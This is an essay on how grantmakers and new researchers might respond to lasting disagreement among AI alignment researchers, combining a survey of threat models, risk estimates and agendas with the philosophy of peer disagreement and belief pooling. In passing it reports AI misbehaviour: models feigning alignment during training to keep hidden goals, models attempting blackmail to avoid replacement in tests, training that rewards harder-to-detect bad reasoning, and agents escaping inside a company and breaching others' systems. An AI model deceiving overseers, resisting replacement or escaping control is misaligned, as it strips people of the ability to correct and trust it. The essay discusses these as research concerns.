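# How funders and newcomers should respond to persistent disagreement among alignment researchers

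## What alignment researchers disagree about, and who has to choose

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. It is one part of AI safety, because someone with bad aims could still use an aligned system to do harm. The field grew from a handful of theorists in the 2000s to teams at AI companies, non-profit institutes and universities. Many alignment researchers think that an AI system more capable than humans could permanently disempower humanity or kill everyone if it pursued the wrong goals. They disagree about how this would happen, how likely it is and which research would prevent it, and long public debates have not settled these questions.

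Grantmakers have to decide which alignment projects to fund, and students and engineers have to decide which to join, before researchers have resolved their disagreements. Philosophers have written about a more general version of this problem, asking whether discovering that capable people disagree should change one's mind, and whose disagreement counts.

### Threat models, agendas and odds

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, gives one in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). In his account, companies stand to earn a great deal from models that can influence the world over long periods, for instance by running a business. Training on such tasks rewards a model for gathering resources and power, because these help with almost any goal. Enough of this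 training produces an agent with its own long-term goals. Most such agents would then behave well during training in order to keep their goals until release. Because their behaviour already looks right, training no longer corrects their goals, which can be anything.

At the start of 2024, Hubinger thought there was a 20–25% chance that this long-horizon story would prove a catastrophic problem. He gave 10–15% to a story in which training accidentally favours a malign "persona" that the model learned from human text, and 5–10% to one in which learning to predict text is enough to create a misaligned agent. By late 2025 he had cut the last figure to 1–5%, because much larger models still behaved like predictors. The long-horizon story still worried him most. He thought the field had barely encountered it yet, so he saw the good behaviour of current models as little evidence about it.

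A research agenda is a programme of work meant to make AI systems safe, based on assumptions about what the problem is. Hubinger's agenda follows from how he ranks the dangers, so he next wants to study the long-horizon case in "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to test remedies.

Researchers often summarize all this in one number, "p(doom)", a person's credence that AI will end in catastrophe. Different people's numbers are hard to compare. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a forum note on the field's internal quarrels, points out that some people have near-term tools in mind when they give the number, while others mean autonomous superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. People also differ in which event they are estimating and under what conditions, as a few figures show. These figures come from that note, from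 Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), and from two accounts of what Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, said in November 2026: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Who | Figure | Event | Condition or period | Source |
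|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | above 90% | "doom" | none given | *MIRI's communications strategy* |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | things end disastrously | developers press ahead as fast as they can | Mowshowitz, in paraphrase |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Transformer |
| Paul Christiano | about 10% | AI takeover | next year | Constantin |
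| David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 5–8% | human extinction caused by AI | no further progress on alignment | Transformer |
| Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research | 7% | existential catastrophe from misalignment | international coordination and heavy investment in safety | Transformer |

Dalrymple and Greenblatt are not on the same side here, though they seem to be. Dalrymple's figure assumes that alignment research stops improving, while Greenblatt's is what he thinks the world could reach by trying hard. Christiano's two numbers don't conflict either, because one is for a single year and the other is for a policy of full speed.

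### How hard alignment is

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in June 2022 and that MIRI, the institute he co-founded, keeps on its website. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system at least as capable as humans across a range of domains.) Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". Developers can learn from a weak system's failure, but if a system strong enough to kill everyone failed, nobody would be left to learn from it. Alignment achieved on weak systems therefore has to carry over to strong ones, and he expects that it won't. He argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing comparable corrects goals that match the intended ones on every test and diverge elsewhere. He cites human evolution as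 a precedent, because it selected for reproduction but produced a species that invented contraception. He isn't asking for perfection, since he would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

Christiano answered within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which begins with a long list of agreements. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that there may be no clear warning, and that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they will not be forced to solve it in time. He also accepted that the first critical try has to succeed, but he rejected the further idea that experiments before that try teach little. He argued that developers train models continuously as they grow more capable, so alignment need not hold across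 one large jump in capability, and that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance. He also expected AI systems to speed up alignment research well before they become catastrophically dangerous. Still, he wrote that "right now we mostly don't know how hard the problem is."

A crux is a claim that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. The main crux of the 2022 exchange was how much we can learn about strong systems from weak ones. *Disagreements about Alignment* (2022), an essay by someone then trying to form a view of the field, describes a spectrum from the view that success on today's systems is as good as success on AGI to the view that it provides no information about AGI.

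Later that year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, privately discussed a related disagreement with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* is Karnofsky's account of the exchange. They imagined a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, trained to imitate one particular alignment researcher. Soares argued that to predict a researcher at the edge of knowledge, the model would have to absorb general habits such as removing obstacles, gaining options and rethinking its aims, and that it would do so well before it learned to avoid plainly dangerous acts in unfamiliar situations. He was about 85% confident of this difficulty, while Karnofsky thought it possible but much less likely. Karnofsky wrote that if such a simple method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful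 AI, then "we just get lucky" was a real possibility and extra effort could improve the odds. If the chance was 10% or less, the world would need large advances in understanding or new ways of training. A difference of ten percentage points about an imaginary experiment could therefore lead two people to back different strategies.

The pessimists have not softened their views. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), a MIRI statement whose writers include Yudkowsky and Soares, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book on the same theme, including the summer when AI agents got loose inside OpenAI and broke into other companies' systems.

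Researchers on the other side give lower odds, though their tone varies. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". His evidence, in *Alignment is not solved*, is that simple interventions work. After some targeted training, attempts by models to avoid replacement through acts such as blackmail fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), agrees that models are becoming better aligned, but not fast enough for the higher stakes that come with their growing abilities. Rohin Shah, another veteran of these debates, is also on this side. An older wiki page, *List of disagreements in AI safety*, quotes him as expecting that the first powerful systems will be only modestly more capable than humans and that aligning machine-learning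 methods directly will be enough to make them safe, though he grants that they pose an existential risk.

Some researchers go further and think the problem is nearly over. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because, as he told Transformer, there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default*, he writes that developers keep applying more training pressure and the models "just get better at following developer intent".

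Leike and Hubinger both concede to the pessimists that the field has yet to meet the hard part, which begins when models do things that people can no longer check. Success so far is therefore strong evidence against the view that alignment is hopeless even for current models, which Yudkowsky never held, but only weak evidence against the view that it fails later. The central disagreement was still unresolved in late November 2026, when two forecasters of AI progress, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, argued over how much we can infer about future AIs from the apparent niceness of current ones. Patel (2026) summarises the exchange in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

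Christiano no longer sounds like the optimist of the pair. According to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping one under control.

### Which work matters

The second split concerns what to work on. It follows the first only loosely.

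Scalable oversight means extending people's ability to supervise systems more capable than they are, usually with help from other AI. Leike wants to build a model that is about as good as a human at alignment research, and whose work people can still read, then have it take on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. He admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, which lack a clear way to grade answers. A reader of his post objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Leike proposes having models replicate their most interesting results, but this does not fully answer the objection because the same model can repeat its error.

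*Mathematical theory.* MIRI spent years trying to work out what a capable agent must be like in principle. One aim was a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without seeking to be shut down. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI failed, and he thinks willingness to be corrected tends to conflict with pursuing any goal. Christiano replied that one small organisation's failure is weak evidence about a problem society has put so little effort into. The *List of disagreements in AI safety* records its compiler's impression that Christiano considered such theory worthwhile but too slow, while others saw no path from it to a working system.

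*Halting development.* MIRI has since changed its priority and now says that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until researchers have solved alignment. Its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions an op-ed urging the US government to lead a global halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes terms that would stop dangerous advances and leave current, safe applications in use. Yudkowsky had already argued in his 2022 list that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. Advocates of a treaty are trying to bring about that worldwide stop.

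People who share the worry disagree about a pause. Barak calls society's unreadiness perhaps the best argument for one, but rejects it as infeasible and doubts that governments would use the time well. Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, disagrees with colleagues who share the worry but fear over-regulation or a halt that never ends. She thinks both dangers are tiny compared with that of stopping too late.

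### One agenda through different threat models

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, shows how a researcher's agenda follows from their threat model. Hubinger fears models that hide their misalignment. Behavioural tests become less useful against such models as they grow more capable, because they get better at appearing aligned. He argues it is less clear that they can also get better at not thinking about the deception, so reading their internal states might still provide feedback when behavioural tests no longer do. He would use interpretability to watch for misalignment during training, and to practise on model organisms whose misalignment is visible only in their internal states.

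Yudkowsky expects much less from the same tools. He argues that even if they revealed that a medium-strength system was planning to kill people, developers still would not know how to build a stronger system without such a plan. If the first developer stopped, another would build the dangerous system a couple of years later. He adds that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly rewards bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

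This last warning applies most directly when developers use the detector's output in training. It does not rule out Hubinger's monitoring, although developers who keep adjusting their methods until the detector stops flagging problems are applying a milder form of the same pressure. Better interpretability cannot resolve the point about rival developers, because that point concerns competition. Anyone who puts it at the centre of a threat model has a reason to prefer the halting agenda, however good the tools become.

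In 2022, Christiano called Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability" and poorly informed about the field. He thought Yudkowsky was attacking particular uses of the tools, when the question is whether future researchers will find any use that works. But he also thought the problem was hard and many enthusiasts were too hopeful. For someone who shares Garriga-Alonso's view, interpretability might remain good science, but there would be little need for it as a safeguard against hidden goals.

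### The funder and the newcomer

A funder with a budget for alignment research may have read the main documents and be able to follow the arguments, but not fully verify them. She can divide her money among agendas, change the division next year and pay others to evaluate proposals. Researchers dispute even whether money helps. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that a billion dollars put into the field "would produce mostly noise", and Christiano agreed that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, though the two would not have picked the same projects to drop.

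A newcomer, perhaps a recent graduate in machine learning, can't divide a career the way a funder divides a budget. Someone who puts 30% of their time into theory and 10% into treaty drafting can't expect to become good at either, and changing course later means losing years of training. Newcomers also start with less information than funders. *Disagreements about Alignment* notes that new researchers have to search forum comments for the best arguments about an agenda's foundations, and may settle for machine-learning journals, where that debate hardly appears.

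An epistemic peer on a question is someone you judge as likely as you to be right about it if the two of you disagree. When exactly one of you must be right, that means giving each of you a probability of one half. A colleague can be the newcomer's peer on how to run an experiment but not on how governments would respond to a treaty. The funder and the newcomer are unlikely to be peers of Christiano or Yudkowsky on the technical questions. More often, they are observing a disagreement between people who know more than they do.

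Funders and newcomers face three questions: how much credence to give a threat model once they know who rejects it, whom to trust when they cannot judge the arguments themselves, and what to do with their money or career. Answering one does not answer the others. A reader of the forum note on MIRI's strategy pointed out, for example, that someone can think doom likely and still expect government intervention to make things worse, or think it fairly unlikely and still want governments to step in.

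A calculation by Christiano shows the same gap for someone choosing a career. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an older interview, he worked with a risk of about 10% and supposed that a thorough effort might cut it to 5%. If one more researcher contributed a thousandth of that change, they would lower the risk by one in 20,000, which he considered "a good deal". That is an estimate of marginal return, the good done by the next dollar or researcher. Suppose a newcomer puts the risk at 90% and believes the whole field's work could cut it only to 89%. With the same thousandth share, joining would lower the risk by one in 100,000, a fifth as much, although this newcomer thinks catastrophe is nine times as likely.

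## The case for moving towards those who disagree

Suppose a newcomer to alignment reads the main arguments and puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%. She then learns that a colleague has read the same arguments and settled on 10%. Neither knows of any evidence the other has missed. Conciliationism is the view that she should move her estimate towards his if she regards him as a peer. The equal weight view, its strongest common form, is that she should give his judgment the same weight as her own.

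The entry on disagreement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the equal weight view into three claims. The first, Defeat, is that a peer's disagreement gives you a reason to think you are mistaken. The second, Equal Weight, is that this reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right. The third, Independence, is that any reason for discounting the peer must come from outside the disagreement. Someone who accepts Defeat but not Equal Weight will move a little towards the peer. Rejecting Independence allows a person to dismiss almost any dissenter, because the argument in dispute always implies that the dissenter is wrong.

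The standard example is a restaurant bill. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, describes two friends who work out their shares in their heads. They have equally good records at this, and neither is tired or drunk. One gets $43 and the other $45. Even opponents of conciliationism typically concede that the first friend should become much less confident in $43, and should not favour it much over $45. She should not settle on $44, which neither of them thinks is right. She also can't conclude that her friend slipped because the answer is $43, since that relies on the calculation in question. The encyclopedia entry compares the friends to two equally reliable thermometers that show 72 and 75 degrees, where holding one of them is no reason to trust it more.

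### Elga's formulation

The philosopher Adam Elga made the view more precise. According to Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, when an adviser disagrees with you, you should go back to a prior conditional probability. This is the chance you would have given yourself of being right, before thinking the question through or hearing the adviser's answer, on the supposition that the two of you would disagree in circumstances like these. In symbols:

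P(I am right) = P_prior(I am right, given that we disagree in circumstances C)

For a peer, the right-hand side is 50%. For an adviser you would have expected to be right in four out of five such disagreements, it is 20%. The rule therefore also covers people who are better or worse judges than you.

An assessment of someone's reliability can be "prior" in Elga's sense even if it is made later. A funder may have made up her mind about a threat model years before she met the researcher who now disputes it. Elga would have her ask how reliable she would consider him if she set aside her own reasoning about that threat model but kept everything else she knows about him.

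The circumstances, C, can change the answer a good deal. Elga imagines a friend who, unlike you, can't think straight in hot weather. If you would have expected to be right in 80% of your hot-day disagreements, then you should be 80% confident that you are right when one occurs. He uses the same idea to explain a more extreme version of the restaurant bill case, in which you calculate that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner and your friend calculates $280. It seems reasonable to favour your own answer here, and the equal weight view allows this, though the case looks like a counterexample at first. The circumstances include the fact that your friend's answer strikes you as insane, and before doing the sum you would probably have said that you were much more likely to be right in a disagreement of that sort.

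You have that advantage only if your friend doesn't have the same reaction. Suppose she finds your $28 just as absurd, and that in past disagreements like this each of you has had to back down about half the time. Then your confidence should return to 50%. Many disputes about AI risk are more like this second case. A newcomer who finds a 1% estimate of catastrophe ridiculous should remember that people who hold it often find 90% ridiculous, and there is no record of who usually has to back down.

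Elga excludes your own chain of reasoning from the circumstances. You may consider how much scratch paper and coffee each of you had, and how confident each of you felt. If you could also consider the details of your argument, you would have to judge the dispute by arguing it again, and the rule would add nothing.

### The horse races

Elga's main argument for equal weight is about two friends who watch horse races. It runs as follows.

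1. Before the races, you think you and your friend are equally good judges, so that if you disagree, each of you is equally likely to be mistaken.
2. The two of you judge a long series of races independently, and then compare verdicts. Nobody tells you which horses won.
3. Suppose, contrary to the equal weight view, that in each disagreement you may be 70% confident that you are right.
4. Then you may conclude that you were right in roughly 70% of the disagreements.
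5. So you may become extremely confident that your record is better than your friend's, and that you are the better judge.
6. But all you have learned is that the two of you often disagree, which is no evidence about who made the mistakes. The supposition in step 3 must therefore be wrong.

If we treat the races as independent, you would be about 95% sure after twenty disagreements that you were right more often than not, and more than 99.99% sure after a hundred. Elga calls this bootstrapping, a term from an older debate about whether you could establish that your colour vision is reliable by looking at many walls and noting that each is the colour it looks. He adds that the procedure is absurd even if you are the better judge, because comparing verdicts does not show that you are. The same argument works against any figure above 50%, and a similar one works against giving yourself less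 weight than a peer.

Alignment researchers are in much the same position as the friends, since nobody yet knows the outcome that matters most. A reader who goes through thirty posts by someone on the other side and finds what she considers thirty mistakes may conclude that he reasons badly. Any mistakes that both sides could check, such as a misquoted result, do count as evidence of that, but the rest show only that she disagrees with him.

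The philosopher David Enoch accepts a limited amount of bootstrapping, arguing that everyone has to start from their own beliefs and that if we could never trust our abilities beyond their proven record, we would end up as sceptics about everything. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, replies that knowing you sometimes make mistakes is different from learning that somebody has just made one. His example is two copy-editors who count the errors in the same article. Suppose they agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree in the remaining 10%, with each of them right in half of those cases. Before comparing notes, either editor should be 85% confident in their own count. That confidence should rise to about 89% if the counts match and drop to 50% if they don't. The editors can therefore trust their own counting in general and still give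 a colleague's count equal weight when the two differ.

I think this reply works for copy-editors, who have a style guide and a known error rate. It is harder to apply to threat models, because the 50% figure comes from a track record, and nobody in alignment has one.

### What may count against a dissenter

These arguments depend heavily on independence. Christensen's rule is that when you judge how far to trust someone who disagrees with you about a claim, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own view of that claim. Without such a rule, he points out, a non-expert could dismiss any number of experts on the grounds that they had reached the wrong answer.

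Independence seems to demand too much in extreme cases. Justin adapts an example from Thomas Kelly, a critic of conciliationism. Rory mentions an article about the Black Death, and her colleague Max, normally as well informed about history as she is, says that the plague never happened. Rory's evidence that it did happen is the obvious reason to discount his view, but Independence appears to forbid her from using it. Christensen answers that she has other reasons to discount it. An honest mistake about something so well known is very unlikely, so Max is probably joking, drunk or paying off a bet.

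Justin prefers to narrow the rule so that Rory has to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. She can't appeal to common historical knowledge, because she and Max are peers on that, but she can appeal to the article, which Max may not have read. Similarly, a newcomer who disagrees with an equally experienced engineer about whether models hide their goals could not rely on the published experiments they both know, but could rely on an unpublished result that only she has seen.

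Justin admits that this narrower rule still has a gap. If Max has read the article too, Rory seems to lose her reason for dismissing him, although his denial is no more believable than before. Justin also leaves open exactly which of Rory's memories count as common knowledge. Christensen's answer works better when both have read the article, but it is little help in alignment, where experts sincerely hold views that other experts find incredible.

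### Turning equal weight into a number

If the newcomer at 80% gives her colleague at 10% equal weight, she still has to choose a new credence. The obvious choice is the arithmetic mean, 45%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 80% is odds of 4 and 10% is odds of 1/9. Their product is 4/9, the square root of that is 2/3, and odds of 2/3 correspond to a probability of 40%.

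The two methods nearly agree here, but they come apart when someone is very confident:

| The two credences | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 91% and 10% | 50.5% | about 51% |
| 99% and 10% | 54.5% | about 77% |
| 10% and 1% | 5.5% | about 3% |
| 50% and one in a million | 25% | 0.1% |

Going from 91% to 99% adds only eight percentage points but multiplies the odds almost tenfold. The result of the geometric rule therefore depends heavily on whether a pessimist who reports "above 90%" means 91% or 99%, and few people can tell which of the two they believe. At the other extreme, the last row shows that one person who is wildly overconfident that nothing will go wrong can almost cancel another person's 50% estimate of disaster.

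The better method depends on what the numbers represent. If one of the two people has the right probability and you have no idea which, the arithmetic mean is correct, because each has a 50% chance of being right. If both numbers are imperfect readings of the same evidence, and people give extreme figures only when they have strong evidence, the case for averaging log odds is stronger. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the arithmetic mean and discusses someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another without knowing whom to trust. Disputes over threat models often resemble that case, since the two sides have different pictures of how AI will develop and at most one can be right.

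When people disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, the geometric rule also gives a different total chance of catastrophe if they pool their credences route by route. Suppose the newcomer's 80% consists of 79% for a takeover by systems with hidden goals and 1% for every other route, while her colleague's 10% consists of 1% and 9% respectively. If they take the geometric means of their credences in these two routes and in no catastrophe, then rescale them to add up to 100%, the total chance of catastrophe is about 22%. It was 40% when they pooled only their credences in whether there would be a catastrophe. The arithmetic mean gives 45% either way.

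But the arithmetic mean also has problems. Jehle and Fitelson's *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) tests it against the standard Bayesian requirements. Credences should obey the laws of probability, and when you learn a fact, your new credence in a claim should be the one you previously held conditional on that fact. Their example uses two abstract claims, which we can take to be that governments will halt AI development and that AI will cause a catastrophe. Each researcher has a credence in each of the four combinations of true and false, and they average their credences for each combination. The table shows the results using Jehle and Fitelson's numbers.

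| | Researcher A | Researcher B | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Chance of catastrophe if there is a halt | 33% | 69% | 59% |
| Chance of catastrophe if there is no halt | 43% | 75% | 50% |

Both researchers began by thinking catastrophe less likely if there is a halt. After averaging their forecasts, both think it more likely, though nobody gave them an argument for this. B is more pessimistic and also more strongly expects a halt, so the averaged probability of catastrophe given a halt mostly reflects B's view. A funder who averaged experts' forecasts in this way could oppose a policy that every one of those experts considered helpful.

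The order also matters, since the researchers get 51% for catastrophe if they average after learning that a halt has happened, but 59% if they average before. Geometric pooling over the four combinations avoids both problems in this example, giving 51% with a halt and 60% without one, but it brings back the problem of how to divide up the possibilities.

Jehle and Fitelson suggest settling for something close to the average. In this example, meeting the Bayesian requirements means allowing a departure from the average of more than a sixteenth, or about six percentage points. Conciliators can then either agree exactly, in which case one may have to move further than the other, or move equally far and remain slightly apart.

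When a newcomer averages her estimate with one peer at a time, the result can depend on the order, because the last peer always gets half the weight. If she starts at 80% and averages first with a colleague at 10% and then with another at 50%, she ends at 47.5%. In the opposite order, she ends at 37.5%. Averaging all three estimates at once gives about 47% regardless of order.

None of this refutes Elga, who says his view does not in general call for averaging. Christensen gives a case where averaging is plainly wrong. He reaches a credence of 92%, already lowered a little because he knows he makes mistakes, and then learns that a peer independently reached 91%. Averaging would lower his credence slightly, but it should rise, because the peer's result suggests he did not make a mistake. Elga's equal weight view covers how far to trust each person, but you still need to know how they reached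 their numbers before you can combine them.

### Does it leave anyone with convictions?

Elga himself raises the objection that equal weight makes people spineless. On almost any hard question, able and informed people hold a wide range of views. If you give each of their views the same weight as your own, you will probably have to suspend judgment about politics, philosophy and much of science. Elga replies that people who disagree about a whole cluster of connected issues seldom regard each other as peers.

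A related complaint is that your own thinking would hardly count. If you have 99 peers, your careful study of a question gets one hundredth of the weight. Elga accepts this when the peers have judged independently. If 99 equally good arithmeticians got a different answer from yours, you should believe them. Independence is a hard condition for alignment researchers to meet, because many of them learned the subject from the same essays and from one another.

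According to the encyclopedia entry, disagreement most strongly supports suspending judgment when many able people have worked hard on a question for a very long time, in the best conditions, without reaching agreement, and those on your side are no better placed than the rest. Alignment fits only partly. The field is young, and the systems that researchers argue about most do not exist yet, so the lack of agreement is weaker evidence that no one will be able to answer the question. But that does not give any one researcher a reason to trust her own answer over a peer's.

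Thinking in credences also makes the objection less serious for someone who has to act. The newcomer who drops from 80% to 45% still has reason to work on alignment, since Christiano's calculation about careers started from a risk of only 10%. Her colleague, who rises from 10% to 45%, now has a much stronger reason than before. A researcher can also suspend belief in a research agenda and still endorse it, in the sense of committing herself to develop it.

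Moving towards those who disagree can make it harder to choose a strategy when the choice depends on a threshold. In Karnofsky's discussion with Soares, the better strategy changed somewhere between a 10% and a 20% chance that a simple training method would work. Two funders who start at 5% and 25% would each know which strategy to fund. If they average their estimates, they both land on 15%, where neither strategy is clearly better.

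### Does the view defeat itself?

Philosophers also disagree about conciliationism. In *No hope for conciliationism*, Dixon (2024) argues that if acknowledged peers should suspend belief in any claim they disagree about, they should suspend belief in conciliationism, since they disagree about that too. This doesn't prove the view false, but it does mean that its supporters are irrational, by their own standard, if they keep believing it while the dispute lasts. Dixon adds that peers will almost certainly dispute any defence of the view, so its supporters can't rely on the defence either.

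Weatherson's *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* illustrates the objection with an example. Apollo is 70% confident that an injured baseball star will play, and his friend Telemachus is 30% confident. Apollo believes in equal weight, so he moves to 50%. He then finds that his peers are evenly split on equal weight itself, which means he should be only 50% confident in that rule. If he gives half his trust to it and half to a rival rule under which he would stay at 70%, he ends up at 60%, which matches neither rule.

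Weatherson argues that Apollo can't stop there. The opponents of equal weight also reject using it to settle the dispute about equal weight, and their credence in it stays at zero. If Apollo keeps averaging his credence with theirs, it falls to 25%, then to 12.5%, and so on towards zero.

One reply is that this kind of self-defeat affects principles that almost everyone accepts. The encyclopedia entry quotes Christensen's principle of Minimal Humility, which is roughly that if you have thought about something casually for ten minutes, and a thousand people who mostly know more than you have studied it at length and independently reached the opposite conclusion, you should give up your own. If a thousand such people rejected Minimal Humility, following the principle would mean abandoning it, but that hardly shows that it is a bad principle. In later work, Elga argued instead that a fundamental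 rule about disagreement has to make an exception for itself. Critics find the exception arbitrary. *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?* comes close to Elga's position, suggesting that if the conciliatory view is right, it may be right to go on conciliating however objectionable that seems.

Justin's answer depends on replacing all-or-nothing belief with credences. Under Dixon's first premise, peers must suspend belief whenever they disagree, but a rule based on weighted averages doesn't always require that. Suppose five philosophers have credences in conciliationism of 90%, 85%, 80%, 80% and 10%. One of them rejects the view, but their average is still 69%, so someone who follows the rule can remain fairly confident in conciliationism.

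This shows that conciliationism need not undermine itself, which is all Justin claims. Whether it undermines itself in practice depends on what philosophers think, and Justin opens his paper by saying the view has received largely negative attention. His example also doesn't answer Weatherson's regress, because even a single dissenter who refuses to move would pull the average down again in each round. The better reply to the regress is that the dissenter's opinion is the same piece of evidence every time, so Apollo should count it only once.

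Justin also argues that much of the dispute is about the broader topic of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether your own thinking is reliable. He describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel and then learns that she may be short of oxygen. Pilots who are short of oxygen feel clear-headed but get such calculations right only half the time. If she should become less sure about the fuel, then evidence about her reliability can change what she ought to believe about the world. Justin thinks conciliationism probably follows if we accept that higher-order evidence can do this, though he grants that philosophers have not settled whether it can.

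A newcomer doesn't have to wait for them. If she starts at 80%, has a peer at 10%, and is only half convinced that she should give him equal weight, she can average the 45% that equal weight recommends with her original 80% to get 62.5%. Weatherson objects that nobody finds such a halfway position intuitive, and that the view loses its appeal without the intuitions behind it. That is a fair objection to a theory of rationality, but it matters less to someone who doubts both rules and needs a number to act on.

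## The case for keeping one's own view

An alignment researcher has worked on threat models for ten years and puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%. She meets a colleague who knows the same papers and arguments and seems just as careful, and he puts it at 10%. If she averages their estimates, she drops to 52.5%. Philosophers who hold a steadfast view of disagreement think she may be entitled to stay at 95%, or at least to move much less than halfway toward his estimate.

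Steadfast philosophers, who defend keeping one's own view, have less to prove than conciliators. As *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2012) explains, conciliators make a claim about every disagreement, while steadfast philosophers only have to find some in which you shouldn't move as far toward the other person's view as your trust in them suggests. Much of the appeal of steadfastness comes from a worry Elga tried to answer, that giving a peer's view the same weight as one's own would leave people agnostic about almost every hard question.

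Part of the dispute is about the word "peer". On Elga's definition, calling the colleague a peer already means giving him an even chance of being right if the two disagree. Kelly's looser definition, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), requires peers to be equally familiar with the evidence and arguments and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. The researcher can accept that her colleague is a peer in Kelly's sense and still think he got this question wrong.

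### The right-reasons view

In that early paper, Kelly defended what philosophers now call the right-reasons view. If you have examined the evidence thoroughly and judged it correctly, a peer's disagreement gives you no reason to change your mind. On this view, the researcher should stay at 95% if the evidence supports that figure, and her colleague should join her there, but she should come all the way down to his 10% if the evidence supports that instead.

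If a researcher admits she is no cleverer or better informed than a colleague who disagrees with her, she seems to have no reason to favour her own answer. Kelly replies to this objection that the two were equals only until they assessed the evidence. If one of them then judged it better, that is a relevant difference between them, just as one of two equally skilled chess players can win a game. The researcher needs to assume only that she did better this time, and can do so without expecting the same next time.

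Kelly also argues that actual disagreement is no more troubling than disagreement we can imagine. His example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two that divides philosophers. If a tyrant eliminated the one-box view by persecuting everyone who held it, the resulting consensus would be no evidence for taking two. In a world where, by chance, everyone who has studied the puzzle finds the one-box arguments more convincing, a student would have the same arguments as a student here, and Kelly doubts that the two students should reach different conclusions. By this reasoning, the researcher should ask how good the case for 10% is, and it hardly matters whether anyone holds that view.

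An imaginary dissenter shows only that someone could find an argument convincing. If a real dissenter usually has good judgment, his opinion is evidence that the argument is better than the person who disagrees with him thought. Kelly later accepted a version of this point.

A 1976 theorem from economics doesn't rule out the researcher's position, though it seems to. Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly go on disagreeing if they update by Bayes' rule, start from the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's opinions (each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows, and so on). Kelly points out that people with the same priors would agree whenever they had the same evidence. The researcher and her colleague have the same evidence and disagree, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

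### Two people who are both wrong

Kelly's main argument against equal weight comes from a later paper, *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011). He imagines that the evidence supports a credence of 30% in some claim, but you misread it and arrive at 70%, while a peer misreads it more badly and arrives at 90%. When you learn of the disagreement, you both follow the equal weight view and settle on 80%. As Kelly reads it, that view makes 80% the reasonable credence for both of you and any lower credence unreasonable. He thinks this makes rational belief too easy to come by.

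Kelly's underlying objection to averaging is that it makes the original evidence irrelevant. The researcher and her colleague end up at 52.5% no matter what the papers they have read support. Kelly compares other people's opinions to litmus paper. We treat red litmus as evidence of an acid because it reliably indicates one, and a forecaster's opinion as evidence of rain for the same reason. But he sees no reason for a rule that counts only the opinions and ignores the rest of the evidence. Such a rule has an odd result even for one person. Before the researcher met her colleague, she knew only her own opinion, so the rule would make her 95% reasonable simply because she believed it.

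A conciliator could reply that averaging is necessary for a reasonable belief but not sufficient. Kelly tests this reply on two peers who start at 20% and 80%, when the evidence supports 20%, and who both move to 50%. The reply implies that only the peer who started at 20% is now reasonable, which Kelly finds unacceptable because both have the same evidence and the same credence.

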